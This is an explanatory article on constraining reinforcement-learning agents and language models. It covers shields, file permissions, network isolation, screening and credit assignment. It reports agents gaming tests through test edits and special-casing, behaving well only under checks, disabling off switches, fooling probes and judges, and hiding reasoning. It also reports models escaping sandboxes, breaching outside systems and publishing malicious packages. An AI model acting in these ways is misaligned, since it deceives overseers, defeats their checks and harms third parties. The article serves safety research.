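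A designer who needs the guarantee can assume the worst about branches the agent hasn't visited. In the coin example this rules out the reckless action on both sides, and in the experiments such shields were no more permissive than absolute ones. It is better to decide in advance where to allow risk, for example by permitting the reckless action only on the left. Heck and colleagues build shields of this kind from records of the agent's past choices. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add recorded choices one at a time, keeping each only if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit.

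The same construction can run while the agent operates, but the shield may change only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it could allow reckless behaviour on the left after one toss and on the right after another, which would repeat the original mistake.

The table shows results from a drone-delivery task with a 20% limit and an agent trained to pursue reward without regard to safety. Without a shield, the agent's risk was 24.0%.

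| Shield | Actions allowed | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 20.7% | 0% |
| Separate check at each step | 100% | 24.0% |
| Built from past records | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| Built during operation | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The step-by-step shield allowed every action in this drone task. It did the same in a power-management task with a limit of just 1%, leaving the risk at 47.9%. The new shields also need data about many different histories. In most tests they came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 rounds of construction, but the drone task took longer. When the agent acted at random in the drone task, the new shields allowed hardly any more than the absolute shield did.

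### When the model is uncertain

All these calculations assume the probabilities are known. In practice, a designer often has to estimate them from trials, and a small sample can be badly misleading. If B fails 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten trials contain no failures. A shield that used the observed rate would then treat B as safe.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with a range of plausible values and assume the worst value in that range. After ten trials without a failure, a 95% interval for B's failure rate runs from 0 to about 31%, so a shield with a 10% limit would block B. After a hundred such trials, the upper end is below 4%, and the shield could allow B. A full shield needs wider intervals, because all of them must contain the true values at once.

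Their shield also prevents the mistake in the chain, by giving the agent a budget for the probability of failure. When the agent acts, it divides the budget among the states that might come next, and the expected total can't exceed what it had. With a budget of 0.1, choosing B leaves an amount $v$ for the next step that satisfies

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,v \le 0.1$$

The only solution is $v = 0$, so the agent has to choose A from then on. Choosing A first would have preserved the whole budget.

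Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on media streaming, a grid world with bombs and a version of *Pacman*. Shields built from simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety target when samples were small or moderate. The robust shields met the target, acting cautiously at first and earning more as data accumulated, though with very few samples it was sometimes impossible to build one. The experiments measured safety on only 15 episodes at a time, so the mathematical proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

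No number of uneventful trials proves that a harmful outcome is impossible, so the method requires the designer to know which outcomes can occur, or at least how rare the rarest of them could be.

### What the learner learns from a blocked action

When a post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action with another, the designer has to decide which of the two actions the learning rule should credit for the reward.

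Suppose the coding agent is equally likely to edit the tests, repair the program or stop. It chooses to edit the tests, the shield substitutes a repair, and the result has an advantage of +1. The table shows how the policy-gradient update would change the score of each action. In the last row, the agent also receives an advantage of −1 for its original choice.

| Rule | Edit tests | Repair | Stop |
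|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the chosen action | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Credit the executed action | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Credit the executed action and penalise the chosen one | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |

Crediting the chosen action reinforces the attempt to edit the tests. While the shield is on, this is harmless and even correct, because choosing "edit" produces a repair. But the policy comes to depend on the shield's correction, and would edit the tests without it.

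Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the executed action. The agent then learns which action earned the reward, but the update no longer matches how the agent chose. As with naive masking, a bad result reverses every sign in the second row, so a failed repair makes the agent more likely to try editing the tests.

A penalty discourages the blocked action, whatever happens to its replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues tried penalties in grid worlds, where the learner always updated the executed action and gave the blocked one either a penalty or the same reward as the executed action. In the larger grid, the only version that found the best route used no penalties and ranked three actions. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a penalty may not remove unsafe actions from the final policy, so the shield has to stay on whether or not blocked actions are penalised.

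When a language model's command is blocked, the model usually gets an error message and the episode continues. If the episode then succeeds by other means, GRPO reinforces the blocked command too, as it does any failed hack in a successful episode.

### Which algorithms learn to work around an override

Besides learning about the blocked action itself, the agent might learn to avoid being blocked. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem for an agent that a person can stop with a red button. If interruptions reduce the agent's reward, it may eventually learn to disable the button. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't affect the quality of the policy it learns after enough training. MIRI's *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016) presented the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents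 that don't resist correction.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a common algorithm, already has this property and that Sarsa, another common algorithm, can acquire it with a small change. Both learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each situation, counting the immediate reward and the rewards expected later. To estimate the later rewards, Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action at the next step, even if a supervisor would stop it. Ordinary Sarsa uses the action that actually happens next, so interruptions lower its estimates for the actions that lead to them.

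Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any device that changes an agent's actions. They split Sarsa into two versions. Virtual Sarsa estimates future reward using the action the policy would choose next, while empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken. They also tested evolution strategies, which try many variations of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward.

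In one experiment, the agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. Honest work earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in the real task, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned one more point in either. Whenever the agent entered the real task, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points. One choice in ten was randomly reversed. The average rewards in the last column follow from these point values.

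| Algorithm | Preferred task | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Always choosing the real task and working honestly would have earned 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ran into the supervisor's check every time, because their estimates don't account for it. Empirical Sarsa learned to stay where nobody was checking. Evolution strategies found the most dangerous policy. It behaves well in the simulation, so it passes the check, and then exploits the flaw in reality. Each result held in all 100 training runs.

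Langlois and Everitt argue that the algorithms with the lowest reward may be preferable here, because their failures make the flawed reward obvious to the supervisor. In a second test, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. But a third test showed a drawback of ignoring changes to one's actions. The agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that disabled the switch avoided it.

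The proofs for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa require the agent to experience every action in every situation again and again. An absolute shield blocks every unsafe action, so the learner's estimate for such an action may stay at its initial value.

The methods used to train language models look more like evolution strategies in this respect. GRPO compares whole attempts by the reward they earned after any intervention. If a shield blocks one kind of cheating but another kind gets past it, the second earns a higher advantage and training reinforces it. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions. A shield for such a learner must also protect itself, for example with a rule against the agent changing the shield's files or settings.

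### Switching a shield off gradually

Removing a shield suddenly is risky because policies come to rely on it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* measured how much removing it gradually helps. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, the first 1,000 with a shield. The researchers then either switched the shield off or applied it with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over six navigation and collection tasks.

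| Treatment | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield gradually let the agent make an occasional mistake, lose reward for it and learn to avoid it, while the shield still blocked most other mistakes. The paper suggests this for shields that are stricter than necessary, where a few violations would be unfortunate but not critical. If the shield were blocking a loophole, the agent would gain reward from the occasional violation and learn to repeat it, as with a mask.

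### What the guarantee covers

The proof behind a shield is about a model of the environment, so it applies to the real environment only if the model includes everything relevant that can happen. The partial-observability paper proves that, for rules that only forbid certain states, a shield remains valid even if its model also includes outcomes that never occur, although the agent loses some freedom.

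A shield's response to an observation that its model had ruled out depends on its design. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any such observation as a win for the agent, because the shield's guarantee covers only environments that match the model. From then on, the shield is not required to block anything. A cautious designer would make the agent stop at that point.

The shield also needs accurate information about the state of the environment. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a drone out of states marked as collisions but can't ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle correctly.

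Suppose the coding agent must never change the scoring tests. It could comply with a simple block on editing them and still change them, by writing a script in the source folder that alters them when the test program runs. A shield that modelled only the agent's own commands would allow the script. If the model also included file writes by running code, the shield would identify the script as the point of no return and block it. Modelling everything that arbitrary code might do is infeasible, so the designer would have to use a coarse model and accept that the shield blocks some harmless programs.

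The size of the environment is another obstacle. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for environments with billions of states, but the tool for computing shields in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* handles only small environments, and someone still has to write the model of the environment. A computer with a file system and a network has far more states than either approach could list.

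Even a perfect model wouldn't help a shield block hacks that its rule doesn't describe. A designer who knew about the redefined test function in Wong and colleagues' experiment could write a rule against it. But to rule out every such trick, the rule would have to require that the program works, which is the unmeasured true objective. Padded code gets past a shield, as it gets past a list of permitted actions, because it leads to no forbidden state.

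## Limiting the tools and files of language-model agents

Nobody can build the model of a whole computer and its network that a shield would need, so developers of language-model agents mostly rely on coarser limits. They restrict the form of the agent's output, the tools it can call, the files it can read or change, and the networks it can reach.

### Why masking words is not enough

A language model produces its answer one word fragment at a time, so a program can easily mask a fragment before the model chooses. But few fragments are harmful in themselves. If the designer masked the word "tests" to keep the coding agent from editing tests, the agent couldn't report "I ran the tests and two failed", but it could still run a command that changes every file in the project.

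The harm comes from whole sequences of fragments, and there are far too many sequences to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 fragments allows about $10^{47}$ different commands of ten fragments each. Almost all are nonsense, but the rest include many ways of changing the same file.

One general tool can make even a careful list of prohibitions ineffective. Suppose the designer removes the agent's "edit tests" command but leaves it a command line, which carries out any typed instruction. The agent can still change the test file by opening it in an editor, copying another file over it or writing a script.

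### Format, tools, files and network

An output format determines which texts count as actions. The designer could require every action to name a tool and a file, and mask any fragment that would break this pattern. If the file name must come from a fixed list that excludes test files, the agent can't name a test file. This is a true mask. But the coding agent also needs a field for the code it writes, and the format doesn't control what that code does. The agent could still write the cheat from Wong and colleagues' experiment in that field.

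A list of tools controls what the agent can ask the computer to do. Instead of a command line, the coding agent might have one tool for reading files, one for writing in the source folder and one for running the tests. But the tool that runs the tests also runs the program the agent has just written, so the agent can do anything that program has permission to do.

If the agent's account doesn't have permission to change the test folder, the operating system blocks any change made from that account, whether through an editor, a script or the program under test. The designer also has to protect the settings that determine which tests run. Reading and writing are separate permissions, so the designer can let the agent change the tests, only read them, or not see them at all.

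An agent with network access can download somebody else's solution, and its mistakes can spread further. A designer can restore a damaged folder from a copy but can't undo what the agent has done to another organisation's computers. But blocking network access cuts the agent off from documentation and software packages, so it may need local copies of both to do the task honestly.

### Cheating when tests are visible, read-only or hidden

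In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the effect of these file permissions. They took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. In one version of each task, they changed a single expected answer so that, for example, a function that should return 2 had to return 3 to pass. In the other, they added a check that contradicted an existing one. The instructions told models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so any model that passed must have cheated.

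GPT-5 cheated on 76% of 349 tasks from real software projects when one check expected a wrong answer, and on 54% when two checks conflicted. It cheated on only 2.9% of 103 self-contained programming puzzles when one check expected a wrong answer. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may cheat at different rates.

Zhong and colleagues identified four kinds of cheating. The last column of the table is an inference from how each one works.

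| Cheat | Example | Do read-only tests prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a test | Reversing the check so that the wrong result passes | Yes |
| Redefining "equal" | Creating an object that counts as equal to any text | No |
| Keeping a record | Counting calls and giving a different answer the second time | No |
| Special-casing | Recognising the test's exact input and returning what it expects | No |

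With full access, the models could read and change the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues also tried read-only tests, undoing any changes before scoring. This restored performance and prevented cheating by editing the tests, but the other kinds of cheating remained.

Read-only tests were particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1 because more than 79% of the Claude models' cheats were test edits. Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the tasks with conflicting checks. By a rough calculation, read-only tests would cut that to at most about 11% if it didn't switch to another method. GPT-5 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of its cheats, so the three that don't involve editing tests made up at least 42%. With read-only tests, it would still cheat on at least 23% of tasks.

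The benchmark tested models without training them further. The result could be worse in training, because rewards would still reinforce special-casing after test edits no longer earned reward.

The drop in performance with hidden tests is harder to interpret. An agent that can't see the tests can't check its work against them, and tests sometimes settle details that the description leaves open. But when Zhong and colleagues read some of the suspicious passes on the original tasks, most were cheating, so some of the lost performance may have come from cheating too.

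A designer could compromise by letting the agent read some tests and scoring it on others, an option the benchmark didn't include. Special-casing the visible tests would then earn nothing on the hidden ones. The designer would still have to make sure the description contains everything the hidden tests require.

Models also cheated more on the software-project tasks when they had more tools. The simpler set-up already included a command line, so the extra tools didn't make any new kind of cheating possible. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models are more inclined to cheat in tool-rich settings because developers mostly train them there. The number of tools an agent has is therefore a poor measure of its abilities or how it will behave.

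### Rules in the prompt

Every prompt in the benchmark forbade editing the tests, yet the Claude models cheated mainly by editing them. A rule in a prompt can influence what an agent chooses to do, but the agent is still able to do what the rule forbids.

The wording of the prompt can greatly affect how often a model cheats. On puzzles with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with an instruction to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change lowered the rate for another OpenAI model, o3, from over 85% to 33%. On the software-project tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

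Letting models end an attempt and ask for human help worked better on those tasks. When they could do this by submitting a fixed phrase, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original tasks fell relatively little, so the coding agent's list of tools should probably include one for reporting an impossible task.

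### Why a list of permitted moves can still be a penalty

*VAM*, short for Verbalized Action Masking, adds training to a rule in the prompt. Its prompt gives the model a chess position and a list of permitted moves. A program reads the model's answer and calculates the reward:

$$\tilde{R}(s,a) = \begin{cases} \mu(s,a) & \text{if move } a \text{ is on the list} \\ -P & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

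Here $\mu(s,a)$ is a score between 0 and 1 from a chess engine, and $P$ is a fixed penalty. A move that isn't on the list or an answer the program can't read also ends the attempt.

The method is meant to make the model try more moves, because ordinary GRPO might keep sampling the same few and learn little from them. The model answers the same position eight times. If none of the answers is the move the engine rates best, the program removes from the list the permitted moves that the model chose and prompts the model again, for up to four rounds.

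On 10,000 held-out puzzles, models trained this way chose the right move more often than models trained with ordinary GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary training. The new method also produced better moves in full games against a chess engine. Training on a fixed set of positions worked better for puzzles, while training on positions from the model's own games worked better for full games.

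These measure chess skill, but for a safety limit the important number is how often the model chooses a forbidden move. A true mask would make such a move impossible, while this method's penalty only makes it less likely next time. The penalty's one advantage over a mask is that the update trains the model to follow the list.

According to the paper, an infinite penalty would make the rule a hard mask, in the sense that the best policy would never break it. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which limits the effect of a large penalty. Suppose one of eight answers is a forbidden move. As the penalty $P$ grows, that answer's advantage approaches −2.65, while the other seven all approach +0.38. A very large penalty therefore also hides the differences between good and bad permitted moves.

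The method also needs a finite list of actions and an exact check of whether the model kept to it, both of which chess provides. A designer could list the coding agent's tools and end the attempt if the agent called any other tool. But no such list could cover everything the agent might do through a command line, and a penalty for forbidden results would again depend on a detector that the agent might learn to fool. It makes sense to describe the permitted tools in the prompt, so that the agent doesn't waste attempts, and to enforce the same list outside the model.

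### When the real limit differs from the intended one

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a partner's configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

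The mistake was also easy to overlook. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, which the company found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An open connection doesn't cause errors or make tasks fail, so ordinary use may never reveal it. A designer can check for an open connection by attempting the forbidden connection from inside the agent's environment before every run.

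The models' own judgement didn't reliably make up for the missing barrier. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation while publishing a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly to finish its task. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

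In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. As in the impossible coding tasks, the model had no easy way to give up.

A limit can also work as configured and still be too loose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions.

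### Taking frontier training offline

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests of hacking ability in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the company's response in August. OpenAI required stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code and reduced standing privileges (access rights that stay active when unused). It also designed its network controls so that compromising one component would not be enough to reach the internet. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at once only 0.01% of the time. A service that both barriers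 rely on can make them fail together, and OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The company reported that the work was very costly and delayed its research.

Another failure followed on 20 September, when a badly configured server let a model get online during a training run. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026).

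In October, OpenAI ended live internet access in all training of its most advanced models, which now search a stored copy of the web. Full isolation isn't yet possible, because running and monitoring the tests requires some outside connections. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. Constantin reports that the models found real flaws, including some that let them escape from their virtual machines. OpenAI said the models found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but the company expects future models to discover flaws it doesn't know about.

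A stored copy of the web would keep the coding agent from affecting outside systems, but the copy might still contain the published fix for the program the agent is supposed to repair. The designer would have to remove any pages with the fix.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. For the coding agent, the documentation could include a record of failed attempts to change the scoring tests and to reach the internet from inside its environment.

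OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. In research, models run in sandboxes that separate them from other systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

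An emergency stop comes after the barrier has failed, so it can only limit the damage. It also doesn't remove what the model has already learned. If the developer resumes training and keeps the episodes in which the model got online, the rewards from those episodes can still reinforce getting online.

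## Withholding credit from chosen episodes, words and time steps

Developers can withhold credit from whole episodes, from some of the words a model writes, or from early steps that lead to reward only later. The simplest method is screening, in which a developer who finds that a model accessed the internet during training, for example, leaves the episodes where it did so out of the update.

### Dropping flagged episodes

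In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the model made 16 attempts at each problem. The training program screened out flagged attempts by excluding them from the group's average and standard deviation and setting their terms in the policy-gradient update to zero.

A penalty can make a hack worth less than an honest attempt, so that training pushes the policy away from hacking. Screening only removes the hacks the monitor catches. It never pushes the policy away from hacking, and any hack the monitor misses keeps its full reward. How much damage the missed hacks do depends on how often the model already hacks. The table assumes a monitor that catches 90% of hacks and never flags honest work.

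| Hacks per 100 attempts | Honest attempts kept | Hacks kept | Hacks as a share of kept attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 47% |

*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, describes such a run. The monitor became less accurate, screening removed more than half of the attempts, and undetected hacks came to dominate the remaining ones.

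### Why perfect labels were not enough

Wong and colleagues also tried screening with perfect labels, which removed every hack from training. Hacking still took over in four of ten runs.

The explanation is that an attempt counted as a hack only if it overwrote the test function and its program was also wrong. When the model overwrote the function but still solved the problem, the attempt stayed in training with full reward, and the update reinforced the overwriting along with the correct program. A model that habitually overwrites the test function will hack whenever its program is wrong.

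A designer can avoid this by screening out every attempt that overwrites the tests, though doing so also discards some correct programs. Wong and colleagues suggest a similar trade, combining screening with a monitor sensitive enough to catch many of the attempted hacks too.

The earlier study looked more encouraging. In three runs of 200 steps with perfect-label screening, the model hacked only 0.9% of test problems. The later experiments used ten runs of 400 steps, which gave hacking more chances to appear.

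### When honest work pays better than hacking

A penalty works if it makes hacking pay less than honest work on average. Wong and colleagues calculate this for a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time. A hack earns 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flag costs 3.0. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time at the point where hacking usually broke out. If the monitor also flags 10% of honest attempts, the expected rewards are

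$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3.0 = 0.8$$

$$\text{honest: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3.0 - 0.1 \times 3.0 = 1.25$$

The same calculation can be done for the other monitors in the study. One was a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model being trained. The researchers had fitted the probe to examples of deception and sycophancy from unrelated tasks. The table uses the error rates they measured before training.

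| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest work flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

On these figures, hacking earns about as much reward as honest work when the penalty comes from the judge, and much more when it comes from the probe. Both comparisons apply before the model learns to evade the monitor, which it did in both cases.

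This calculation is only a rough guide. It implies that the 70% monitor should do worst, but that monitor suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. Its errors were random, so the model had no pattern to learn. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's robustness may matter more than its accuracy before training. More capable judges scored about the same as Qwen3 235B before training but were more robust during it. The model trained with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with Qwen3 235B.

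The calculation also suggests why easier tasks help. Under the 90% monitor, an honest attempt with a solve rate of $p$ earns $0.2 + 3p$ on average. The untrained model solves the hard problems 20% of the time on average, so an honest attempt at one earns 0.8, the same as hacking. Its average solve rate on the easier set is 49%, which raises the reward for an honest attempt to 1.67.

Easier problems also made hacking rarer when a monitor was in use. Hacking started about 70 steps later on average, and the final models scored about 4 percentage points higher on the same test problems. To check whether the easier problems had only delayed the hacking, the researchers doubled the length of the unmonitored runs on the easiest set, and hacking rates barely changed.

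### Screening compared with penalties

When the monitor was a probe, penalties led the model to shift its internal representations so that the probe scored its hacks lower. Screening completely prevented this shift, but the model still learned to hack in ways the probe had missed from the start. When the monitors were language-model judges, screening had no benefit.

The larger the penalty, the more a lower monitor score increases the model's reward. When the penalty was twice the reward for a correct answer and rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving wrong answers that the probe didn't flag. When penalties were small, the model hacked despite being penalized. Across the settings tested, giving the monitor more influence over the reward reduced hacking but shifted the model's representations more.

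That shift can do harm even when no hacking occurs. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the penalty prevented hacking entirely, but afterwards the probe recognised only 48% of known hacks, down from 89%. A developer who relied on the same probe after training would have had a much weaker monitor and could not have detected the change from the model's answers.

Screening may damage the skill being trained less than penalties do. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with penalties from equally accurate monitors, probably because a penalty also counts against the good parts of a program. But four of the screened runs ended with hacking rates above 20%, compared with one of the penalised runs.

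Wong and colleagues tested their recommendations in two more environments. In the first, the model answered patients' medical questions and got half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the second, it wrote short biographies under a reward that counted detail double, and learned to invent facts. The researchers made the monitors more sensitive, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and used probe screening and, in the biography task, a stronger judge.

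| Environment | Monitor | Change in hacking rate | 
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Probe with screening | −22.4 points |
| Medical answers | Judge | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe with screening | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, the probe and judge versions both reduced hacking to the rate of a model trained without the loophole. The probe version lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge version caused no measurable loss. In the biography task, the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged, and screening and easier problems made the results slightly worse.

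Overall, the study found no method that fully removed hacking without affecting performance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reported better results in similar coding and medical environments. Its best methods roughly matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The medical results show that this is possible, but the coding results, from ten runs per setting, give reason to doubt that it is reliable.

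### Cleaning the data before training starts

Screening can also happen before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often first train a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, some of which may be hacks. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training on such solutions in *Countdown-Code*. Their model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It could edit both the problem file and the test file, so it could pass by solving the problem, changing the target or rewriting the test. Researchers can rarely measure the true objective exactly, but here they can do so by checking the expression against the original problem.

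Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then had the other six imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because the researchers had kept every solution that passed the test. That was enough to change the outcome for several models. Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking 96% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B still didn't hack.

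Of several remedies compared on Qwen2.5-7B, removing the hacks from the imitation data worked best. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems, the highest rate of any treatment. Penalties during reinforcement learning kept hacking below 20% while the model continued to improve. Warnings in the prompt also suppressed hacking, but the stricter version reduced the share of problems solved to zero.

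The penalties were flat deductions of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from a reward of 1. Even with the largest deduction, a hack got 0.25, more than a failed honest attempt. Honest attempts still get a higher reward on average if the model solves more than 25% of problems. With the smallest deduction, it would have to solve more than 75%, which fits the finding that larger penalties worked better.

Unlike the penalties in the Qwen3-4B experiments, these didn't depend on a judge that the model could fool. Every hack in this environment involves editing a file that should stay the same, so comparing the files before and after catches all of them. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test screening during reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether screening would have worked as well as the penalties.

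Cleaning the data requires checking a fixed set of examples against the true objective, but only once. It can't help when the model discovers the hack by itself, as Qwen3-4B did even though it had hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers before training.

### Why rewarding the answer changes the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers want that text to stay informative so that a monitor can check it for signs of hacking. Wong and colleagues note that penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals can lead it to hide the hacking instead of stopping. An obvious response is to show the monitor that sets the penalty only the answer.

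A model may learn to obfuscate its chain of thought even when the monitor sees only its outputs. Wong and colleagues cite *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (2026), by Drori, Marks and colleagues, as evidence that this may happen. The policy-gradient formula shows how it could. The reward for an answer gives credit to every word before it, including the reasoning, and what the model writes in its reasoning affects its answer.

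Suppose a model hacks every time. In half of its attempts it first writes out a plan to overwrite the tests, and in the other half it doesn't mention the plan. Suppose also that stating the plan tends to produce a more blatant hack, so a monitor that reads only the answers flags 90% of the attempts with a stated plan and 30% of those without one. If each hack earns a reward of 1 and each flag subtracts 1, the average reward is 0.1 with a stated plan and 0.7 without one. Training therefore makes the model less likely to state its plan, even though the monitor never read the plan.

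The developer can prevent this by crediting the two parts of the reward separately:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \Big( \sum_{\text{all words}} A^{\text{task}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \;+ \sum_{\text{answer words}} A^{\text{penalty}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big)$$

$A^{\text{task}}$ is the advantage from solving the task and $A^{\text{penalty}}$ is the advantage from the penalty. The reasoning still gets credit for success at the task, so the model can learn to reason better, but the penalty no longer acts directly on the reasoning. In the example, open and silent plans now have the same task reward, and training no longer directly favours silence.

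Training on the answer can still change the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters produce both. A model that learns to write innocent-looking answers may start to write innocent-looking reasoning as well. Using separate networks for the reasoning and the answer would prevent this, but would require training and running two networks. With either kind of separation, the hack still earns its task reward, but the reasoning is more likely to reveal it.

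### A loan decision that shaped an earlier summary

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows how a final reward can change text a model wrote earlier, and what happens when that text no longer receives credit for the reward. In the experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then saw only the rewritten version and accepted or rejected the loan. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did.

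With ordinary training, the model scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. The tone of the summaries conveyed the nationality. A summary presented the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, as sound, but stressed how little income was left over for an otherwise identical English applicant. When the researchers changed the nationality on an application and kept the correct decision the same, the model's performance dropped sharply.

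They then trained the model so that the reward for the decision gave no credit to the summary. The model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference. The same network wrote the summary and made the decision, so in this case separating the credit was enough without separating the parameters.

In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it. The researchers suspect it was disinclined to mention nationality even before training. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that penalties cause hiding, though it is still good evidence that a reward for a later decision can change how a model writes earlier text.

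### Keeping later rewards from earlier steps

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it applies the same idea to any task with several steps. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for hacks that take more than one step, where an early action earns little by itself but sets up a high reward later. In ordinary training, the action at step $t$ gets credit for all the rewards that follow:

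$$r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Under MONA it gets credit only for

$$r_t + v_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $v_t$ is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

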